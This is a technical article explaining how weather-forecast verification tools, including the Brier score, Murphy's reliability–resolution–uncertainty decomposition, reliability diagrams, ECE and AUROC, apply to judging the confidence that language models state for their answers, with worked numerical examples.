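# Judging language models' stated confidence with forecast verification methods

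## What a stated probability is and how weather forecasters learned to check it

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists developed much of its methodology, as the statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery noted in 2007. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can attach a probability to what they have written.

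ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, for instance, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The prompt asked for a letter from A to D and for a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that the letter was right. A sample question asks for the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. Suppose a model picks B and writes 90.

Checking the book shows whether B is right, but not whether 90% was the right confidence to state. B could be wrong even if 90% was sound, because one in ten answers given with that confidence should be wrong. If B is right, that outcome is also consistent with a confidence of 60% or 99%. A single outcome can refute a stated probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%.

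A long record of answers makes it possible to check a stated probability. If a model attaches 90% to each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. If only seventy are, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a result that low would occur less than once in a million such sets if the true frequency were 90% and the questions were independent. The online guide *Forecast verification*, by a World Meteorological Organization working group, therefore checks probabilities in sets rather than one at a time. Language models can quickly produce enough answers for such sets. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that five small models, when asked for a confidence figure, gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

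### Finley's tornadoes

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the first substantial work on verification to a dispute in 1884. That spring, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct.

Nearly all of that success came from occasions when there was no tornado. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 tornadoes, and he correctly forecast "no tornado" on the remaining 2,680 occasions. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

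Gilbert said the mistake was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. They occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%. This is the base rate, the frequency of the event over the whole set, which meteorologists also call climatology. A percentage of correct forecasts means little unless we know what percentage would have been correct using the base rate alone.

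Within months, three critics proposed alternative scores. Gilbert subtracted the hits that random forecasting would have produced (about 2 of the 28) and got 0.216, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had caught, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he had forecast one, 72 of 2,752, to get 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142 by a third method. The results differed because the three disagreed about what a forecaster deserves credit for, and all of their arithmetic was correct. On both Gilbert's and Peirce's measures, a forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero.

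### A score that does not tempt the forecaster

Finley had no way to express doubt in his forecasts. Later forecasters expressed it in words, but used them inconsistently. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, Stallard remarked that some forecasters wrote "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%. Numbers remove that ambiguity, but they also allow a new way to cheat, since a forecaster who knows the scoring formula can choose the number that will score best.

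At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and looked for a score that would give no reason to do it. The result, in the form now usual for events that either happen or do not, is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a language model gives three answers with stated probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60%, and only the second answer is wrong. The squared errors are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so the Brier score, which is their average, is about 0.33. If the first two probabilities had been 70%, the score would have been about 0.25, because the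 squared error would have risen by only 0.08 on the first answer and fallen by 0.32 on the second.

Now suppose that a forecaster believes the event has probability q, and reports p. The event happens with probability q and then costs (1 − p)²; otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when p = q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

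Some plausible-looking scores don't reward forecasters for stating what they believe. One example is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this score, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the forecaster does better by stating 70%.

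Brier tried the score on ten actual rain forecasts, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.095 on today's scale, or 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs to 2. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another, but knew the base rate and stated 30% every time, would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. That constant forecast is the probability version of Gilbert's "no tornado", and a forecaster has to beat it to show any skill at telling days apart.

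A language model has no separately recorded belief to compare with the probability it states. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt also doesn't mention a score, so it gives the model no reason to prefer an honest number to any other. The score creates that incentive only if developers train the model on it. Still, if answers of some kind turn out correct with frequency q, stating q for them gives the lowest expected score, whether or not the model believes it and whatever process produced the number. Verification of language models therefore measures what Murphy called quality, the match between a forecast and what happened, rather than consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgment.

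### The whole record

Brier saw that a single average leaves out a good deal. He grouped a longer series of 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that rain had followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of those at 80% or above. The forecaster was overconfident at the top of the scale and needed to lower those probabilities. Brier added that one must also know how often the forecaster used each part of the scale.

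Such analysis needs data, and meteorologists eventually had more of it than anyone else. The US National Weather Service began to issue rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. In their review *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, Murphy and Robert Winkler called the field unique for its very large, closely evaluated sets of probability forecasts.

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, then gave the subject its general form, in what Glahn (2004) considered perhaps the most important paper Murphy coauthored. They took as the object of study the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, that is, how often each forecast value occurred together with each outcome. Finley's four counts are a small case of it. An invented record of 200 answers from a language model, which uses only two levels of confidence, shows how it works:

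| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

One can read the table in two directions. Across the rows, 75% of the answers marked 90% were correct, and 50% of those marked 60%. This is what a user wants to know on seeing a "90%". Down the columns, 69% of the correct answers carried the higher figure, against 43% of the wrong ones, which shows how well the figures separate right from wrong. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, writes the two readings as two ways of factoring one distribution, with f for the forecast and x for the outcome:

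p(f, x) = p(x | f) p(f) = p(f | x) p(x)

The last factor, p(x), is the base rate, here 130 out of 200, or 65%. Anything else computed from the record, including the Brier score, summarizes the joint distribution and loses some of its information. Brown counts 25 independent numbers in the joint distribution when forecasters choose among 13 probabilities, compared with three in a table like Finley's.

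The Brier score of the invented record is 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.2275 it would have been if the model had stated 65% for all 200 answers. The model's figures are still informative, because the answers marked 90% were correct more often than the others. But the figures are too high in both rows, which raises the score slightly more than distinguishing the two groups lowers it. Murphy's division of the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty measures these two effects separately.

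### From rain to answers

The same scheme applies to language models with few changes. The forecast is the model's stated confidence. The event is usually "this answer is correct", though it can also be the success of a longer task or something in the outside world, such as an election result. The outcome is the grade, 1 or 0. When the event is a correct answer, the base rate is the model's own accuracy, so it can differ between models on the same test. In *ConfidenceBench*, it ranged from 55.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same 200 questions.

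Errors in recording outcomes affect every figure calculated from them. Finley conceded that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so a tornado that no one reported could count as no tornado. Automatic graders can also record outcomes incorrectly. Ghosh and colleagues had a person recheck 200 machine-assigned grades and found five errors, all correct mathematical answers that the grader had marked wrong because of their formatting. Evaluators also need a rule for missing forecasts. When a model refused a question or gave an unreadable reply, ffrench-Constant and colleagues entered a random letter at 25% confidence, because leaving such cases out would make the models that refuse most on hard questions look better than they are.

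A weather service issues one official probability of rain. For a model's answer there are several candidates:

- Stated confidence is a number or label that the model writes when asked. It requires nothing but access to the model's text.
- Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, often their average logarithm. Some commercial services do not disclose these probabilities.
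- Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree in meaning, and its cost grows with the number of repetitions.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict correctness, or the consistency of repeated answers, from the model's internal activations. It requires access to the inside of the model.

A token probability is only the probability of the next token, given the tokens before it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that no quantity that arises during generation is the probability that the answer as a whole is correct. All four are therefore forecasts that need checking, and the same tools work for each.

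The analogy has one serious weakness, because a weather forecaster does not make the rain, whereas a language model produces the answer whose correctness it forecasts and could change the outcome by answering differently. A model's confidence can also depend on whether the answer is presented as its own, an effect with no counterpart in rain forecasting. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models exam questions with a proposed answer, presenting the same answer sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. On average, the models' stated percentages were 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own. For verbal labels, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points on the same scale. Because the answer was the same in both conditions,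 its correctness cannot explain the difference.

The words "reliability" and "uncertainty" also have technical meanings in forecast verification. Reliability is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that is right 65% of the time and states 65% for every answer is perfectly reliable in this sense, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is the variability of the outcomes, not the model's doubt, so it stays the same whatever probabilities the model states. For a yes-or-no event, it equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, with a maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are correct.

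## Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

The reliability term, REL, measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. The resolution term, RES, measures how well the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. The uncertainty term, UNC, depends only on the base rate.

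Two hypothetical language models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in 600 answers, of which 540 (90%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 400, of which 160 (40%) are right. Model B is overconfident in both groups. Model A's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

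### Murphy's formulas

To compute the terms, sort the answers into groups by stated probability. Pₖ is the probability that the model stated for group k, nₖ is the number of answers in that group, and qₖ is the share of them that are right. N is the number of answers in all, and ȳ is the base rate. Then

REL = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − qₖ)²

RES = Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − ȳ)²

UNC = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The sums run over all groups, and nₖ/N weights each group by its share of the answers.

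For Model B, REL is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.0015 + 0.016 = 0.0175. Despite the name, a high reliability term means poor reliability. Model A has a single group, in which the stated probability and the frequency are both 70%, so its REL is zero.

RES compares the frequency in each group with the base rate. For Model B it is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.70)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.060. Model A has only one group, whose frequency equals the base rate, so its RES is zero too. The stated probabilities are used only to sort the answers into groups and do not appear in the formula for RES. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) notes that the term could be computed even if the forecaster used labels that weren't numbers.

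UNC is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. The Brier scores are therefore 0.21 for Model A and 0.0175 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.1675 for Model B.

The same formulas show why the record of 200 answers in the previous section scored slightly worse than its base rate. Its REL is also 0.0175, but its RES is only 0.015, so the errors in the stated confidence worsened the score slightly more than the sorting improved it. Model B has the same REL but four times the RES.

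### Three forecasts for the same answers

Murphy's own derivation was long and relied on quadratic equations and geometry. In 2017 Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gave a much shorter one, which also makes the terms easier to interpret. It compares three forecasts for the same set of answers:

- The issued forecast consists of the probabilities that the model stated.
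- The recalibrated forecast replaces each stated probability by the frequency that went with it. For Model B, 95% becomes 90% and 60% becomes 40%.
- The base-rate forecast is 70% for every answer.

Write BS for the Brier score of each. Adding and subtracting the same quantity gives an equation that is true whatever the three forecasts are:

BS(issued) = [BS(issued) − BS(recalibrated)] − [BS(base rate) − BS(recalibrated)] + BS(base rate)

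Siegert proved that the two differences in brackets are REL and RES, and that the last term is UNC. The proof needs only a formula from the previous section. If a share q of the answers in a group are right, stating p for all of them costs (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average. In group k, the three forecasts therefore cost:

- issued: (Pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)
- recalibrated: qₖ(1 − qₖ)
- base rate: (ȳ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

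In each group, stating the issued confidence Pₖ gives a mean squared error that is (Pₖ − qₖ)² higher than stating the recalibrated value qₖ. The weighted average of this difference over the groups is REL. Stating the base rate ȳ instead gives an error that is (ȳ − qₖ)² higher than stating qₖ, and the weighted average of that difference is RES. The whole set can also be treated as one group with frequency ȳ, so stating ȳ throughout gives a mean squared error of ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is UNC.

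Model B's Brier score is 0.1675 with its stated confidences, 0.150 if each is replaced by the true frequency for its group, and 0.210 if all are replaced by the base rate. REL is the difference between the first two scores, 0.0175, and is the penalty for stating confidences that differ from the true frequencies. RES is the difference between the last two, 0.060, and measures how much a user who knew the true frequencies would improve on the base rate. For Model A, the stated confidence, true frequency and base rate are all 70%, so REL and RES are both zero.

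*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that RES is also the variance of the recalibrated probabilities, which for Model B are 90% on 600 answers and 40% on 400. The outcomes (right or wrong) have a variance of 0.21, and Model B's confidence accounts for 0.060 of it, or 29%. The remaining 0.150 is variation within the groups, where the model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

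Siegert's version does not specify how to recalibrate the forecasts, and the choice of method affects REL and RES. Siegert tested it on forecasts of whether each European summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the previous one. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139. Recalibrating them with the observed frequencies in five groups gave a REL of 0.022 and a RES of 0.125, while using a smooth curve gave 0.010 and 0.113. With only 27 summers, the group frequencies may partly reflect chance, a problem that also affects small sets of language model answers.

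### What recalibration can repair

Anyone with a record of Model B's past answers can improve its forecasts by reading every "95%" as 90% and every "60%" as 40%. If the frequencies stay the same on new questions, REL falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.150. This kind of correction doesn't help with Model A, because the answers it gives with 70% confidence are already right 70% of the time. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution.

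This is because a rule for replacing numbers can use only the old numbers. If it gives each group a different new number, the groups and their frequencies don't change, so RES doesn't either. If it gives two groups the same number, they merge, and RES falls or stays the same. For example, replacing both of Model B's figures with 70% would turn it into Model A. No rule could turn Model A into Model B, because Model A gives every answer 70%, so the rule would have no way to pick out the answers that deserve more.

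*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved a more general version. One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if the second's statistical record could be reproduced by processing the first's forecasts, with random draws if necessary and no further knowledge of the events. The second forecaster then has at most as much resolution as the first. Model B is sufficient for Model A, but not the reverse.

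Raising RES requires new information about the individual answers. Suppose repeated sampling splits the 400 answers that Model B marked 60% into two groups: 200 with consistent replies, of which 120 are right, and 200 with inconsistent replies, of which 40 are right. The groups have frequencies of 60% and 20%, compared with 40% before the split, and RES rises from 0.060 to 0.076.

Real rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, show the difference. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, analyzed 86 daily forecasts from the summer of 2016, using a recalibration method that never assigns a lower frequency to a higher forecast. UNC was 0.244. The 52-member ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, worse than always forecasting the base rate, because its REL of 0.066 exceeded its RES of 0.044. A statistically corrected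 version of the same system had a REL of 0.018 and scored 0.232. Its RES was lower, at 0.030, but 86 days are too few to conclude much from that drop. A method based only on past data had a RES of 0.056 and the best score, 0.206.

Similar evidence exists for people. Yates describes a training experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on the terms of Murphy's decomposition as they answered factual questions. REL improved and RES stayed about the same, but Yates cautions that the experimenters had apparently explained REL in detail and RES hardly at all. Yates also reports that the meteorologist Sanders found that miscalibration made up a small share of the Brier score in weather forecasting, and that forecasts made four days ahead were worse than those made one day ahead largely because they had less resolution.

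REL still matters, because a user who takes Model B's 60% at face value will accept answers that are wrong more often than right. But REL is the easier problem to solve, given enough suitable past answers.

There is also reason not to expect very high resolution from a model that judges its own answers. Yates gave the example of a person who must say whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer and then state their confidence in that answer. Perfect resolution over many such questions would require the person to always know whether their answer was right, and Yates found it hard to imagine how anyone could do that without knowing the correct answers. On two-option questions, a model that recognized all its wrong answers could correct them by switching to the other option.

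### The reliability diagram

All three terms can be found in a reliability diagram, the standard plot for probability forecasts. Each point represents a group of forecasts, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* explains that a perfectly reliable forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because the event happened less often than forecast.

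Model A's diagram has a single point, on the diagonal at 70% on both axes. Model B's has two points, one at 95% across and 90% up, the other at 60% across and 40% up. They lie 5 and 20 percentage points below the diagonal. REL is the weighted average of the squared vertical distances from the diagonal.

Meteorologists call the horizontal line at the base rate, here 70%, the no-resolution line, because all the points would lie on it if every group had the same frequency. Model B's points are 20 percentage points above the line and 30 below it, and RES is the weighted average of the squares of those distances. The height of the line determines UNC.

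Some versions, such as the one in *RelDiag*, a tool from the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ), add a no-skill line halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line. A group on this line adds equal amounts to REL and RES, so it does as well as the base rate would have done on the same answers. Groups closer to the diagonal do better than the base rate, and groups closer to the horizontal line do worse. Both of Model B's groups do better than the base rate. In the earlier record of 200 answers, the group marked 90% did worse, because its frequency of 75% was 15 points from the diagonal and only 10 from the base rate of 65%.

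A good diagram includes a histogram of the stated probabilities, because the position of the points does not show how many answers each one represents. A point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of answers and barely affect REL.

Flat stretches in the diagram indicate weak resolution. In the Niamey ensemble's diagram, rain followed about 48% of the forecasts whether the ensemble had given a probability of 40% or 81%, so a higher probability within that range did not mean that rain was more likely.

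### Skill scores, ECE and AUROC

Researchers usually summarize forecasts with a single figure, and the common choices depend on different terms of Murphy's formula.

The Brier skill score is the fraction by which a forecast improves on a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − BS(forecast) / BS(reference)

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the reference. It has no lower limit, as the Developmental Testbed Center's guide *Probabilistic Skill Scores* notes. If the reference is the base rate, the reference's Brier score is UNC, and the skill score becomes (RES − REL)/UNC. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.0425/0.21, or 0.20. *Brier Notat*, a course note from the University of Oslo, also divides RES by UNC, which gives 0.29 for Model B, the skill score it would have after recalibration.

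Siegert argued that the reference should be the forecast one would otherwise use, which need not be the overall base rate, and that a weak reference exaggerates skill. In forecasts of European summer temperatures, replacing the long-term average with a forecast based on the previous summer as the reference reduced the resolution term by almost half. For a language model, past accuracy in each subject would be a stricter reference than overall accuracy.

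Work on machine learning more often reports the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |Pₖ − qₖ|

This is REL with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes it as the mean absolute analog of the calibration part of the Brier score. When models state many different values, researchers group them into bins and let Pₖ be the average confidence in bin k. Alves and Vermeersch, for example, use ten bins of equal width.

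Model B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, and Model A's is 0. Model A scores better on ECE even though its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. ECE doesn't reward resolution, so any model can get a perfect ECE by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A developer who selected models for low ECE could end up with one that does this. The problem also occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear difference in ECE between stated confidence and sampling agreement, although sampling agreement had more than twice the resolution.

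The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), by contrast, ignores reliability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. With a threshold between Model B's two confidence values, those shares are 540 of 700 (77%) and 60 of 300 (20%). Model B's AUROC is 0.79. Model A's is 0.5 because all its answers have the same confidence.

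Only the order of the confidence values affects AUROC. If Model B stated 99% and 98% instead of 95% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but its Brier score would rise to 0.289, far worse than Model A's. AUROC also doesn't change with the base rate, as long as the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers stay the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) adds that AUROC need not be proper, so it is unsuitable as a reward for honest probabilities.

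RES and AUROC both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but RES ignores the direction. Suppose a reversed Model B states 60% for the 600 answers of which 90% are right and 95% for the 400 of which 40% are right. The groups are the same as before, so RES is still 0.060, but AUROC falls to 0.21, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reversal also raises REL to 0.175. A user who knew about the reversal could still exploit it. Yates gives the example of a market analyst whose stocks always rise after a forecast of 20% and never after one of 70%. An investor could make a fortune by doing the opposite of what the forecasts suggest.

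| | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated | Model B, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.1675 | 0.150 | 0.325 |
| REL | 0 | 0.0175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| RES | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.55 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The method that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan used for Niamey does not allow the frequency to fall as the forecast rises, so it would instead recalibrate both of the reversed model's values to 70% and give it a resolution of zero. This constraint is based on the view that a falling curve is usually an artifact of the data.

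Some statisticians object more deeply to AUROC because it amounts to averaging the loss from mistakes over many possible thresholds, with weights that depend on the distribution of the forecaster's own scores. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, quote David Hand's conclusion that AUROC "evaluates different classifiers using different metrics". They extend the argument beyond yes-or-no events and recommend the resolution term instead. AUROC and the resolution term still often agree. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, plotted entries from a forecasting contest and found that AUROC tracked the resolution term closely but the Brier score only weakly.

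### Other proper scores

A score is strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected result. DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1982 that every strictly proper score for yes-or-no events, not just squared error, can be split in a way similar to Murphy's. Bröcker extended the result to events with any finite number of outcomes, which covers forecasts that spread their probability over options A to D.

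The general version needs two quantities. The entropy e(q) is the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probability q. The divergence d(p, q) is the extra cost, on average, of stating p instead. Then

expected score = average d(Pₖ, qₖ) − average d(ȳ, qₖ) + e(ȳ)

where the averages weight each group by its size. The terms are again REL, RES and UNC, in that order. For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), which gives back Murphy's formulas.

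The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which charges a forecaster −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A right answer at 95% costs 0.05 and a wrong one costs 3.00. The entropy is then the one familiar from information theory, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(p, q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

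For Model B, the two scores split as follows:

| | REL | RES | UNC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0175 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.1675 |
| Logarithmic | 0.045 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.509 |

Model A's logarithmic score is 0.611, so Model B does better on both scores. The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near the ends of the scale, so the gap between 95% and 90% makes up 28% of REL under the logarithmic score and 9% under the Brier score.

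The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when the stated confidence is 0% or 100%. If Model B stated 100% instead of 95%, its Brier score would rise only from 0.1675 to 0.172, but its logarithmic score would be infinite because 60 of those answers are wrong. A single wrong answer would be enough, and the infinite penalty would fall entirely in REL. The same thing happened to the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues examined. The forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite logarithmic score. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat a wrong statement of zero probability as "an unforgivable sin". Whether such a severe penalty is appropriate depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

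### Yates's covariance decomposition

Murphy's terms describe how often answers are right at each level of confidence. Yates proposed a decomposition that starts from the other direction and compares the confidence given to right answers with the confidence given to wrong ones. With p for the stated probabilities, p̄ for their average and y for the outcomes, it is

Brier score = UNC + Var(p) + (p̄ − ȳ)² − 2 Cov(p, y)

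The covariance, Cov(p, y), is UNC times the difference between the average confidence on right answers and the average confidence on wrong ones. Yates considered it central to forecasting skill. For Model B those averages are 87% and 67%, so the covariance is 0.21 × 0.20 = 0.042. Its average confidence over all answers is 81%, 11 points above its accuracy, so the squared bias is 0.0121. The variance of its stated probabilities is 0.0294. The total is 0.21 + 0.0294 + 0.0121 − 2 × 0.042 = 0.1675, as before.

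This version separates general overconfidence from other faults, whereas REL combines them. It also shows how much of the variation in confidence is unnecessary. A model that stated 87% for every right answer and 67% for every wrong one would have the same covariance as Model B, with a variance of only 0.0084. The other 0.021 of Model B's variance is scatter in confidence among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Unlike RES, though, the covariance doesn't measure information alone. Recalibrating Model B raises it from 0.042 to 0.060, because the stated confidences of 95% and 60% are closer together than the frequencies of right answers at those two levels.

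Yates applied the decomposition to 38 students and faculty members who gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games, so always stating 65% would have scored 0.2275, and only nine people did better. The best forecaster scored 0.176, one near the middle 0.243 and the worst 0.369. All three underestimated the home teams by 12 to 16 points on average. They differed mainly in how well they distinguished home wins from home losses. The best forecaster gave home teams a probability 28 points higher in games they went on to win than in games they lost. The difference was 3 points for the middle forecaster and −7.5 for the worst.

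Murphy's formula would have been hard to apply to each of these people separately. They marked their probabilities on a continuous scale, so many groups would have contained a single game. A group of one is always entirely right or entirely wrong. If every group were like that, RES would equal UNC, and even the worst forecaster would appear to have perfect resolution.

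## Estimating the three parts from a limited number of answers

Token confidence raises the same problem as the basketball forecasts, because it can take a different value for every answer. Evaluators usually group the answers into bins, but Murphy's three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Chance also distorts the terms when there are few answers, with or without bins.

### What binning leaves out

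As before, Model B states 95% for 600 answers, of which 90% are right, and 60% for 400 answers, of which 40% are right. If an evaluator uses only two bins, below 50% and above it, all 1,000 answers fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 70%. REL is 0.11² = 0.0121, RES is zero and UNC is 0.21. These add up to 0.222, but the Brier score is 0.1675.

The bin hides the difference between the answers marked 95% and those marked 60%. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that two more terms make up the gap:

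Brier score = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV = (1/N) Σ (p − p̄ₖ)²

WBC = (2/N) Σ (p − p̄ₖ)(y − qₖ)

The sums run over all answers, p̄ₖ is the average confidence in an answer's bin, and qₖ is the share of right answers there. WBV, the within-bin variance, measures how much confidence varies inside the bins. WBC, twice the within-bin covariance, measures how much confidence and correctness vary together inside the bins. For Model B, WBV is 0.0294 and WBC is 0.084, and 0.2221 + 0.0294 − 0.084 gives back 0.1675. With a single bin, the formula is the same as Yates's covariance decomposition.

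Stephenson and colleagues add the two terms to the resolution because no one-to-one recalibration can easily remove them. The resulting "generalized resolution", RES − WBV + WBC, is 0.055 for Model B, close to the 0.060 found without bins. The difference between generalized and ordinary resolution is the skill that users lose if they see only a bin label, such as "high confidence", instead of the number.

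With Siegert's score differences, the parts always add up without extra terms because the leftover goes into REL instead of RES. In the example, replacing all of Model B's stated confidences with 70% would raise the Brier score from 0.1675 to 0.21, so REL is −0.0425. Siegert's remedy for a negative REL is to treat the issued forecasts as already calibrated, which makes REL zero. That would be a mistake here because Model B is overconfident at both levels and the bin is too wide to show it.

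The gap between the Brier score and the sum of its three ordinary terms varies in practice. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than usual, and with few bins the sum was as much as 25% higher than the score. In Siegert's forecasts of European summers, the gap with five bins was only 0.00007, because WBV and WBC, both close to 0.003, nearly canceled.

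When a model states only a few distinct values, each value can be its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, consider this very reasonable for Finnish rain forecasts issued in multiples of 10%. The same applies to most stated confidence.

### How chance inflates the terms

A model can be perfectly reliable and still get a REL above zero. Suppose that answers with confidence pₖ are right with probability exactly pₖ. Among nₖ such answers, the observed frequency will still differ somewhat from pₖ, with a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ. REL weights each squared gap by nₖ/N, so nₖ cancels out:

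expected REL = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N

The sum runs over the occupied groups. With ten bins of equal width and all confidence values at the midpoints (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%), the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) is 1.675, so a perfectly calibrated model has an expected REL of about 0.008 on 200 answers. That is nearly half of Model B's REL. Using twenty bins would double the expected REL, and using 2,000 answers would cut it to a tenth.

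The same scatter usually inflates RES, because frequencies that vary by chance also spread around the base rate. A model that is right 70% of the time and picks its confidence at random from ten values has a true resolution of zero, but with 200 answers its expected RES is 9 × 0.21/200, or about 0.009. The multiplier is nine rather than ten because the base rate is calculated from the same answers as the ten frequencies, which reduces their scatter around it.

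That absorption can also outweigh the scatter. If every group is almost always right or almost always wrong, the frequencies barely vary by chance, and RES comes out slightly too low. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, accordingly found that the usual formulas overestimate REL and underestimate UNC, but can err in either direction on RES. They proved that no unbiased decomposition exists and proposed one with smaller biases. It estimates the scatter from the data and subtracts it:

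S = (1/N) Σ nₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

T = ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(N − 1)

REL′ = REL − S

RES′ = RES − S + T

UNC′ = UNC + T

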